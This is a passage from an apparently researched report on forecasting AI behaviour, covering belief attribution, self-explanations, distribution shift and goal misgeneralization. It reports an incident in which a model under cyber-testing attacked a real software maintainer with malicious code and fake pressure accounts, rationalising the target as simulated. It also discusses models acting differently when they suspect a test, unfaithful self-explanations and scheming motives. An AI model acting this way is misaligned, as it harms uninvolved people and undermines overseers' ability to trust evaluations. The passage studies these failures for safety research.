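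To look for beliefs inside the model, the researchers also trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry but showed the agent and the goal in roughly the right places. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

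But the maps predicted the model's moves less accurately than the assumption that it saw the grid correctly. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the reconstructed map and about 87% on the real one. The maps did better when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct, which was also the problem with the flexible goal. They also altered the model's activity in a single layer at the points they had read the maps from. This had no effect on its moves, so it isn't clear that the model was using the information in the maps.

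### Belief or role-play

Some researchers doubt that current methods can establish what a model believes, even with much more data. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises this problem for tools meant to detect deliberate deception. Testing such a tool requires examples known to be deceptive. A false statement isn't enough, because deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something false, so labelling an example as deceptive already requires attributing a belief and a goal to the model.

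Smith and colleagues take one example from MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The model plays a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, and added stage directions about its posture and adrenaline. MASK scores this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed there was a real President to deceive. When they followed such prompts by telling the model it could stop role-playing and asking it to describe itself, it almost always dropped the character.

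They then told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. This time it was very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise, though strong evidence could do it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction probably changed what the model believed about its own identity. So when Gemini says "I am Qwen", it could be pretending or sincerely mistaken, depending on the prompt. The belief also seems to belong to the persona, since the weights were the same throughout.

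Attributing beliefs is hardest when a model may be lying. Normally, a researcher can find out what a model believes by asking in several ways and checking that the answers agree, but a model that is keeping up a lie will give false answers that also agree. The researcher then has to infer the belief from other conversations where the model has no reason to lie, and it may believe something different there.

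Philosophers called interpretationists reply that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder quote this version from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On this view, there is no hidden fact about whether Gemini really believed that it was Qwen. "It believes this" and "it is playing a part" are rival hypotheses that predict different behavior. A model playing a part should stop when told to, while a model whose belief has changed should continue until it meets contrary evidence.

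Smith and colleagues recommend similar tests. They imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors, or it may be trying to mislead its owner. Watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical helps distinguish these explanations, and changing a model's prompt can help in the same way.

For forecasting, the interpretationists' reply is largely right. If two attributions agree about everything a model will do in deployment, it makes no difference which one the forecaster uses. But two attributions may agree in every test anyone can run and differ only where a mistake would be harmful, for example over whether a model would drop its good behaviour once it was sure that nobody was watching. A forecaster could predict every test result correctly and still miss this. "Well enough" is also vague.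 The decisions of Smolin and Wilder's weaker models rose with z, but only noisily, and the definition doesn't settle whether that qualifies.

### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model's assigned target was a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed in 9 of 43 runs, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

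While it worked, the model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". This suggests the fairly reassuring attribution that Mythos 5 wanted to complete the challenge, would not have harmed real people to do it, and believed that the maintainer was part of the simulation. In its first account of the incident, UK AISI couldn't say how far the model had believed this. Researchers can test the attribution. If it is correct, the model should attack less often when it has more evidence that the maintainer is real.

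Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident to find out. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from it. The researchers took a summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the responses, so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

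After about four additions, on average, the model said more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Contrary to the prediction, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. Only a direct prohibition made much difference. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

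The replay started from a run in which the model was already about to attack, so it measures how such runs continue, not how often they begin. The size of the gap between what models say and what they do also depends on the question they are asked. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would do harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three of them. Everything in the replay was simulated, so a model that noticed this could have correctly concluded that attacking would hurt nobody. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay for that reason.

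The original attribution could still be right if Mythos 5 believed the new information when questioned but disbelieved it while working. Smolin and Wilder's results make it plausible that a belief can differ between two continuations of one conversation. But the way the model defended its belief points to a different explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, such as treating signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as proof that the maintainer was an AI. Mythos 5 gave more of these reasons than any other model they compared, and they saw no equally bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was real. The model also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support this.

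They call this motivated reasoning, and it undermines the usual procedure. A forecaster who derives an action from a goal and a belief assumes that the goal doesn't change the belief. If it does, changing the evidence may have little effect. A better attribution for Mythos 5 might be that it wants to finish its task and adopts whatever view of the target allows it to continue. If so, its attacks should depend much more on practical obstacles and direct orders than on information about the victim. The replay fits this hypothesis but can't test it, because the hypothesis came from the replay.

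A larger experiment in the same report offers some independent support. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 invented hacking challenges, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it did not try, it mostly cited practical barriers in its reasoning.

In the same experiment, GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery and Claude Opus 5 attempted it in 1% of runs, so base rates alone would give almost the same forecast for both. Their reasoning suggests different forecasts if the attack were made easier. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical barriers, while Opus 5 mainly objected that the attack would be harmful or out of bounds. If those reasons are genuine, an easier attack should raise GPT-5.5's rate and leave Opus 5's about the same. But Opus 5 may have held back because it thought it was being tested, since the newer Claude models suspected an alignment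 test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Checking this would require a more convincing setting, which might show whether suspicion of a test explains Opus 5's low rate.

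## Using what a model says about itself

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave reasons for holding back in the hacking experiments, but those reasons help a forecaster only if what a model says about itself is related to what it does next. Researchers have tested this relationship for explanations, stated values and the reasoning a model writes before it replies. How much these help depends heavily on what other information the forecaster already has.

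### What an explanation is worth

Suppose a model reads a patient's record and says that the patient has heart disease. An observer, who may be a person or another model, sees the record and the answer, and predicts what the model would say if the patient were twenty years younger. The observer makes this prediction once before reading the model's explanation and once after. Researchers then give the model the changed record and check both predictions.

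Counterfactual simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers to changed questions like this one. The worth of the explanation is the gain in accuracy,

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

To pass this test, an explanation only has to help the observer predict what the model will do, which is all a forecaster needs. It doesn't have to describe the computation that produced the answer.

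### Why the results conflict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the test on 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions came from tables of real records and asked, for example, whether a patient had diabetes or whether an employee would soon leave. The changed question used another real record that differed in at most two features. Each model's explanations raised the average accuracy of five observer models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.4%, so the explanations removed about 28% of the observers' errors.

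The two strongest observers gained about 5 points, and the three weaker ones gained 11 or 12. Part of the gain came from predicting fewer changes that didn't happen. When the model's answer stayed the same, observers without the explanation predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, and the explanation reduced this to 12% to 20%. An observer who knew from past records how rarely such small edits change the answer could have avoided some of those errors without any explanation.

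Some explanations suggested the wrong prediction. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation, though they would have got some of these wrong without it. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

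Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a much less encouraging result in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They searched models' replies, mostly to real users' prompts, for behaviour that looked odd, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Observers read the whole exchange and predicted which edits would change the behaviour. Explanations from two Qwen models did not improve the predictions of any of the five observers.

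Karvonen and colleagues then trained the two models on tens of thousands of explanations from such investigations. After training, the models' explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. In a separate test, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, judged a personal dispute after the user had given an opinion, and the researchers asked why it had reached its verdict. Before training, it almost never mentioned the user's opinion. Afterwards, it cited the opinion as a reason in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't, which suggests that it had not learned to distinguish the two. The larger model had learned to do so to some extent, citing the opinion in 61% and 31% of these cases respectively.

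People also gain little from a model's explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no factual questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 correct predictions in 700 that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some people switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. For example, one person read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

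| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues | Hong and Roth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Yes-or-no judgements, mostly about records | Oddities and mistakes in open-ended replies | Yes-or-no answers to factual questions |
| Change | Up to two features of the record | An edit that an investigator thought might matter | A reworded or altered question |
| What the observer sees without the explanation | Question and answer | The whole exchange, including the full reply | Question and answer |
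| Observers | Five models | Five models | 28 people |
| Gain in accuracy | 3.8 to 10.8 points | None before training | 2 points |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the first two studies got different results because their tasks differed, which seems right. A model that judges a medical record can list the features it considered, and the next record changes one or two of those features. Gemma would probably not have made its mistake if it had noticed that the parameter names were misleading, so its explanation is likely to leave out the cause. The strength of the observers can't explain the different results, since even weak observers gained nothing from the untrained models' explanations in the second study.

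The baselines also differ. An explanation can add more to a bare "yes", which gives an observer almost no information, than to a long reply, which already shows a good deal of how the model approached the problem.

Asking an assistant why it made a false claim about a search will probably add little to a forecast, because such a claim is closer to Gemma's mistake than to a medical judgement, and the forecaster usually has the whole log.

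Another problem with all these tests is that researchers could simply put the changed questions to the model, so nobody needs the explanation. Explanations would be most valuable where researchers can't check this way, for instance in deciding whether Opus 5 held back because it suspected a test. In such cases, a model might also have a reason to misreport its motives, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold for a model that does.

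### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

An explanation might help because the model has information about itself that outsiders lack. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Explanations from GPT-5 models removed 35.9% of observers' errors, and the substitutes removed 31.7%. In all five model families the model's own explanation was better, but the substitute gave around nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the value therefore came from a sensible account of how a model might decide such a case, which another capable model can supply.

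In a related test, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about one of the two models to predict how prompt edits would affect that model. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by asking models to describe what they would do. Each model's answers predicted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own, with a difference of 0.02 on the study's measure of predictive accuracy. Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well as asking it about itself. Other models' descriptions of themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own description did, scoring 0.35 compared with 0.24.

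A forecaster should therefore treat a self-description mainly as evidence about the class of models, even though it uses the word "I". If a model says it would never hide an error, that is a reason to expect capable assistants in general to be honest, but only a very slight reason to expect this one to be more honest than the others.

### The reason a model gives and the pattern in its choices

With a record of a model's choices, a forecaster can work out its priorities without asking. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all of them. The models also named the attribute that had mattered most. Using the choices from 400 problems on each subject, Freedman and Toni fitted the formula

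logit P(A) = β₀ + Σ β_f × d_f.

Here d_f is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight on that attribute inferred from the model's past choices. The "driver" of a choice is the attribute whose β_f × d_f most favours the option the formula predicts.

Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety, 0.4 for durability and 0.3 for adherence, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and two on safety, while Drug B is two levels better on durability and one on adherence. The contributions are 1.2, 1.8, −0.8 and −0.3, which add up to 1.9 and give an 87% chance that the model picks A. Safety contributes most to this choice even though efficacy has the largest weight. An explanation from the model that named efficacy would be correct about its general priorities but wrong about the main reason for this choice.

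Across four models, each tested with and without extended reasoning, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The attribute the model named matched the fitted driver 61.0% of the time. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because guessing would get 50% of the choices right but only 25% of the drivers. Mismatches were more common when the two largest contributions were close together (42.0% of cases) than when one clearly dominated (11.0%).

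The fitted driver is only an inference, so Freedman and Toni tested it by deleting attributes from the problem. In 314 cases where the driver differed from the attribute the model gave as its reason, deleting the driver changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, while deleting the stated attribute changed it 36.0% of the time. The stated reason was therefore a useful guide to the choice, but a worse one than the driver.

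The weights amount to a goal attributed to the model, based on a count of its past choices. They come from stylised problems, and a forecaster would need a new set of choices for decisions that involve other attributes. Still, anyone who has such a record should fit weights to it before relying on the model's stated reasons. Models may report their own probability estimates more accurately, since these predicted their decisions well in the kidney and Werewolf experiments.

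### Stated values and actual choices

A model's general statements about its values predict its behaviour even less well. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. The models then chose between courses of action in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts. The correlation between the values they claimed and the values their choices favoured was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who did a shorter version.

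The ten models' choices, however, correlated with one another at 0.99 or more. A forecaster could therefore predict which values a new model will favour far better by copying another model's choices than by asking the new model. The correlation compares totals for each value, so two models could still differ about a particular situation. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also found similar preferences in 20 models, which had to carry out the tasks they chose. But models' rates of false claims about file reviews were very different, so a forecaster has to check whether models share the behaviour being predicted.

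Models' self-ratings can be inversely related to their behaviour. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), higher self-ratings on several traits generally went with less of the corresponding behaviour.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in specific situations. On average, the probability of following a principle differed between the two by 37.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 35.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of that gap comes from the design of the questions. One is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, but in the matching test the model must choose "she" or "he" for a nurse, with no neutral option. Another is whether people in general put looks before money when choosing a partner, which isn't about the model's own preferences. The figures are therefore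 only weak evidence that the models contradict themselves, though they are better evidence that an answer to a general question is a poor forecast of a specific choice.

### Reasoning as data

A model's written reasoning can also mislead when read as an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' reasoning helped observers less than the models' explanations did, perhaps because the reasoning was about five times as long.

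Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, use a model's reasoning without assuming that it means what it appears to mean. They train a copy of the model to produce a number instead of text. This copy, called a Behavior Forecaster, takes the question, reasoning and answer from one run as input and predicts one of two things.

The first is whether the model would give the same answer again. To get the correct values for training, Levy and colleagues ran each question ten times and calculated, for each run, the share of the other nine that gave the same answer. If seven of the ten runs agreed, each of those seven gets a value of 6/9, or 0.67.

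The second is how much the answer depends on each part of the question. They removed one statement or piece of evidence, ran the model ten more times, and measured how far the frequency of the original answer fell. If the answer appeared in all ten runs before the removal and in four afterwards, the value is 0.6.

They compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read ordinary text versions of the same runs. The table gives rank correlations with the measured values, where 1 means an identical ordering and 0 means no relationship.

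| Model being forecast | Task | Behavior Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Same answer again | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Effect of removing text | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Same answer again | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Effect of removing text | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |

This is a frequency method, even though its input is the model's own words, because every training value is a count from repeated runs. The forecaster in effect learns reference classes from the text. If runs with certain patterns in their text repeated their answers, say, 60% of the time, it predicts a similar rate for a new run with those patterns. If "I'm certain" tends to appear in runs whose answers later change, the forecaster can treat the phrase as a sign of instability, whereas an ordinary reader would probably take it as confidence.

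The forecasters had one advantage in this comparison, because they had trained on thousands of scored runs and the two large models had seen none. Most of their lead in predicting whether OLMo would repeat its answer came from logic puzzles, where the forecaster scored 0.627 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.069. Claude did slightly better on factual claims checked against Wikipedia, with 0.607 against 0.580.

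The reasoning does not always matter either. Without it, the correlation for repeated answers fell from 0.568 to 0.316, but the correlation for removed text fell only from 0.723 to 0.714. Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is important for both tasks, but these figures support that only for repeated answers.

Like other frequency methods, the forecasters were less accurate on unfamiliar cases. When Levy and colleagues trained them on two sets of problems and tested them on a third, the correlations for repeated answers ranged from 0.005 to 0.242. Brief training on the new problems raised them to between 0.193 and 0.539. Forecasts about removed text transferred better to new problems, with correlations of 0.368 to 0.650 before extra training.

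Both target models are small, with about seven billion and two billion parameters, and both tasks use short answers that a program can compare. Levy and colleagues haven't tested the method on long agent tasks or on misbehaviour. Rare misbehaviour would need a different way of collecting the training values. If a model makes false claims about its tools in 206.8 of every 100,000 replies, ten runs of a typical prompt have about a 2% chance of producing at least one such claim, so nearly every value in the training data would be zero.

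## Telling when conditions have changed too much

The Behavior Forecasters lost most of their accuracy on some unfamiliar problems, although the models they were forecasting hadn't changed. Every method described so far can fail in the same way, because it applies evidence from one set of conditions to another. Researchers call a difference between the two a distribution shift. A forecaster can ignore some shifts and correct for others, but some make the old evidence almost useless for forecasting under the new conditions.

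### Five kinds of change

Even if nobody retrains the model, its circumstances can change in at least five ways.

| Change | Example | Can a forecaster repair the old frequencies? |
|---|---|---|
| New mix of uses | Customers who used to chat now hand over long tasks | Yes, if the old data include enough of each use |
| New affordances | The assistant can now send email | No, someone has to create new cases |
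| New incentives | Many tasks are now impossible to complete honestly | Partly, if some old cases had the same incentive |
| Interaction among copies | Agents that used to work alone can read one another's notes | No, unless the old data include groups of a similar size |
| A model that can tell observation from deployment | The model behaves well whenever it suspects a test | No, because every count comes from observed behaviour |

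These changes often happen together. A company that turns a chat assistant into an agent changes the mix of uses, adds tools, and may start running hundreds of copies at once.

### Correcting for a new mix

Suppose an assistant makes false claims in 10 of every 100,000 chat replies and in 400 of every 100,000 replies during agent work. If 99% of its replies are chat, the overall rate is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 400 = 13.9 per 100,000.

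If agent work grows to 40% of replies, the rate becomes

0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 400 = 166 per 100,000.

The total is twelve times higher, though the assistant has become no worse at either kind of work. A forecaster who copied the old total would miss the increase. Reweighting avoids this by multiplying each use's old rate by its new share and adding the results. Equivalently, the forecaster can weight each old reply by the new share of its use divided by the old share. Each agent reply then counts 40 times, and each chat reply about 0.6 times.

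Those large weights make the forecast less precise. A sample of 100,000 old replies would contain only 1,000 from agent work, with about four false claims among them. With only four false claims, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 110 to 1,020 per 100,000, so the new total could be anywhere from about 50 to 415.

Reweighting also assumes that the rate within each use stays the same. The agent rate of 400 per 100,000 might be an average over short tasks, which make up 90% of agent work and fail at a rate of 50, and long tasks, which fail at a rate of 3,550. If half of the new agent work is long tasks, the agent rate will be 1,800 and the overall rate will be 726. A forecaster who had divided the replies only into chat and agent work would still predict 166. Finer divisions would catch the change but leave fewer cases in each group, which is the same trade-off as in choosing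 a reference class.

The method fails where the old data hold no cases. If the assistant had never done agent work, its rate of false claims there could be anything from zero to 100%, and the new total anything from 6 to 40,006 per 100,000 replies. Even a small gap matters when the behaviour is rare. If 0.1% of the new traffic is of a kind missing from the old data, it could add as many as 100 false claims per 100,000 replies, seven times the old total. Before relying on a reweighted forecast, it is worth estimating how much of the new traffic the old data don't cover.

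### When there is nothing to reweight

When a model is given a new tool, its past frequencies don't cover how it will use that tool. An assistant that couldn't send email has sent no unwanted emails in a million replies, but the rule of three gives no upper limit on the rate here, because it could have sent one in none of those replies. The developer can give the model a simulated email tool and count what happens, as OpenAI did with simulated tools for coding agents. This produces a new set of frequencies, but the old ones still can't be used to predict how the model will use email.

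Changes in incentives are easier to handle. If 2% of past tasks were impossible to complete honestly, a forecaster can count how often the model cheated on those and reweight for a deployment where 30% are impossible. This doesn't work for an incentive that was absent from all the past tasks.

Interaction among copies can raise the rate of misbehavior without making any copy more capable of it or more willing. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a one in 1,000 chance of discovering a way to cheat. If they work in isolation, one copy will discover it on average. If any copy can post its discovery where all the others will read and use it, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds the cheat and all 1,000 use it, so the average number of cheating copies rises to 632. Unlike failures with a shared outside cause, these failures spread because one copy's action changes what the others do. A trial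 with ten connected copies would probably miss the problem, because there is only a 1% chance that any of them would find the cheat.

If a model behaves differently when it can tell that someone is watching, collecting more data under those conditions doesn't help predict what it will do when it can't tell. Even a million harmless replies would limit only the estimated rate of harmful replies under the same conditions. Replays of real conversations are useful only while the model can't distinguish them from real use.

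### How far a known goal can take a forecaster

Attributed goals are supposed to help in these situations, as they do with Dennett's mouse. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out the limits of such predictions under very favourable assumptions. They assumed that the agent always takes the action it expects to be best and understands its old setting perfectly. They also assumed that the observer knows the agent's goal and has seen the results of every available action in that setting.

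The agent's beliefs take the form of a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for how each one gets its value. An intervention, written do(z), replaces the rule for a variable Z with a fixed value z and leaves the other rules alone. Bellot and colleagues call an agent grounded if its own model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision d in the old setting,

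P̂_d(V) = P_d(V),

where V stands for all the variables, P̂ for the agent's beliefs and P for the facts.

The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The result, Y, is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Y also depends on the patient's blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can see which type a patient is. The AI is then asked to treat people who also take a second drug that sets Z to 1. The table shows two world models the AI might have. Each pair of numbers gives Y under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1.

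| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual result, both models | Result with Z set to 1, model A | Result with Z set to 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

In the old setting, treatment 1 is better under both models, and the models agree about every measurable probability. They differ only over patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never 1 in that setting. With the second drug, an AI with model A will choose treatment 1 and an AI with model B will choose treatment 0. An observer could therefore know the AI's goal, and know that it was right about everything in the old setting, but be unable to predict which treatment it will choose.

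### What the theorems allow

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. To rule out a decision d*, the observer must show that some other decision d looks better to the agent under every world model that fits the old data. The agent's preference gap, Δ, is the result it expects from d minus the result it expects from d*. The smallest possible Δ across these models must be above zero.

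Their first theorem covers a change that sets Z to a known value z. Among the old cases where the agent chose d, let s be the share that were in situation c and already had Z = z, g the average result in those cases, and u the share where Z had any other value. Write s*, g* and u* for the same quantities under d*. In situation c, an observer can rule out d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

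g × s / (s + u) − (g* × s* + u*) / (s* + u*) > 0.

The first fraction is the worst result d could have in the new setting, given what happened in the old one. The second is the best result d* could have. When the agent has no information about the individual patient, both denominators equal 1 and the calculation is simple. Patients who already had Z = 1 keep their old results, and the rest count as failures in the worst case and successes in the best case.

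Treatment 1's worst case is 0.4, because types 1 and 4 do well and the other three types might all do badly. Treatment 0's best case is 0.8, which is 0.2 for type 4 plus 0.6 for the three unknown types. The difference is −0.4, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. In the reverse comparison, treatment 0's worst case minus treatment 1's best case is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, so the observer can't rule out treatment 1 either.

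No results could have settled the matter here, because with only 40% of patients at Z = 1, the worst case for either treatment is at most 0.4 and the best case for the other is at least 0.6. Suppose instead that 90% of patients already had Z = 1, and that the share of all patients who both had Z = 1 and did well was 80% on treatment 1 and 10% on treatment 0. The worst case for treatment 1 would be 0.8 and the best case for treatment 0 would be 0.2, so an observer could confidently predict treatment 1.

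The same calculation applies to a model that can tell when it is being watched. Let z mean "nobody is watching". As the share of old cases with z approaches zero, the worst case for any action approaches 0, the best case for any other action approaches 1, and the difference approaches −1, so the observer cannot rule anything out.

A second theorem covers agents that an observer has seen in several settings, such as a hospital where some patients already take the second drug. A(rᵢ, rⱼ) is the same difference as before, but with the worst case for d taken from setting i and the best case for d* taken from setting j. The observer can rule out d* if and only if A(rᵢ, rⱼ) is above zero for some d, i and j. Adding a setting can therefore make d* easier to rule out, but never harder.

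The third theorem is the most discouraging. Suppose the agent learns that the rule for Z has changed but not how. Then, whatever the old data look like,

min Δ = −1 for every pair of decisions,

and an observer can rule out no action at all. In the medical example, the unknown change might give every patient the opposite blood pressure from before. Every patient would then be in a condition that nobody had observed in a patient of that type. The AI could believe that treatment 1 always fails under those conditions and treatment 0 always works, or the reverse, without contradicting anything it had seen.

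A fourth theorem shows that telling the agent more about the new setting can narrow the range, though not always by enough. Bellot and colleagues imagine moving the AI to older patients, 90% of whom have Z = 1, compared with 40% before. Δ could still be as low as −0.55 in one direction and −1 in the other, so their result rules out neither treatment. If we assume that patients whose blood pressure has changed will respond like those who had that blood pressure all along, we can reweight the old results to get a success rate of 48% for treatment 0 and 93% for treatment 1, which would clearly favor treatment 1. The theorem doesn't rely on that assumption, and an agent might not either.

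### How much the limits matter in practice

Weaker assumptions make prediction harder still. If the AI's beliefs about the old setting may be wrong by up to ten percentage points, the two minimum gaps in the original example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI has learned to pursue a stand-in for the patient's health, and the stand-in is good in at least 90% of the cases where the patient does well, the gaps are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the stand-in relates to the patient's health, both gaps are −1. Someone studying a language model is often closer to this last case because, as Smith and colleagues point out, researchers are frequently unsure of both a model's goals and its beliefs.

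However, the theorems show what is possible without considering how likely it is. They give model B the same weight as model A, however strange its beliefs about medicine might be. A forecaster may have good reasons to think that a language model trained on medical writing believes something close to what doctors believe. Unlike Bellot and colleagues' observer, the forecaster can also ask the model about the second drug, or run a copy on simulated patients who take it. This evidence makes a forecast from goals useful in a new setting, where the goal alone may not be enough even if it predicted the model's behavior perfectly in the old one.

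A related theorem by Richens and Everitt gives more reason for hope. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that learns which intervention is in force and then chooses what to do. If the agent does as well as possible under a wide range of interventions, an observer who knows its goal can work out its causal model from its choices. If the agent makes no mistakes, the observer can recover exactly how everything that affects the goal is connected.

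An observer can reliably infer an agent's model of the world from its behaviour only if the agent is competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent doesn't reliably achieve its goals, it is possible to construct a false model of the world that would make the same behaviour look competent. An observer who inferred that model would be rationalising what the agent did. A record from many different conditions is therefore much more useful than a long record from one, both for attributing goals and for estimating frequencies.

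### Motives that look the same in training

An agent's past behaviour can fit more than one goal, as well as more than one world model. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave an early demonstration. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end. Either goal, getting the coin or reaching the end, would produce the same behaviour in training, so an almost perfect record of collecting coins didn't predict what the agent would do once the coin was elsewhere.

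*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a system for good results. In one of its examples, an agent that was supposed to learn to visit places that earned points instead learned to imitate whoever was demonstrating the route. A later survey, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), cautions that nobody could show conclusively that such systems had learned a goal at all. Wrong goals are also often hard to tell from failures of skill. However the agent is best described, the experiments clearly show that how often a system has done something may not predict how often it will do it once conditions change.

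*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) applies similar reasoning to language models. Training strengthens the patterns inside a model that lead to highly rewarded behaviour. To judge how strongly training will favour a motive, a forecaster asks what a model with that motive would do in training, and whether that behaviour would help the motive survive into deployment. A motive in this sense, like an attributed goal, is only a tool for predicting behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could all do extremely well by this test.

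| Motive | Why it does well in training | What it predicts in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward, or something close to it | High scores are what it is after | Probably continues to do whatever is rewarded locally |
| Scheming: seeking a long-term outcome that requires being deployed | High scores are a means of reaching deployment | Tries to gain lasting power |
| A patchwork of narrow drives | Each drive raises scores in some tasks | Depends on the drives, and may look much like training |

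Mallen and Shlegeris compare the selection of motives to updating probabilities on evidence. If motives A and B produce the same behaviour in training, then

P(A | training) / P(B | training) = P(A) / P(B),

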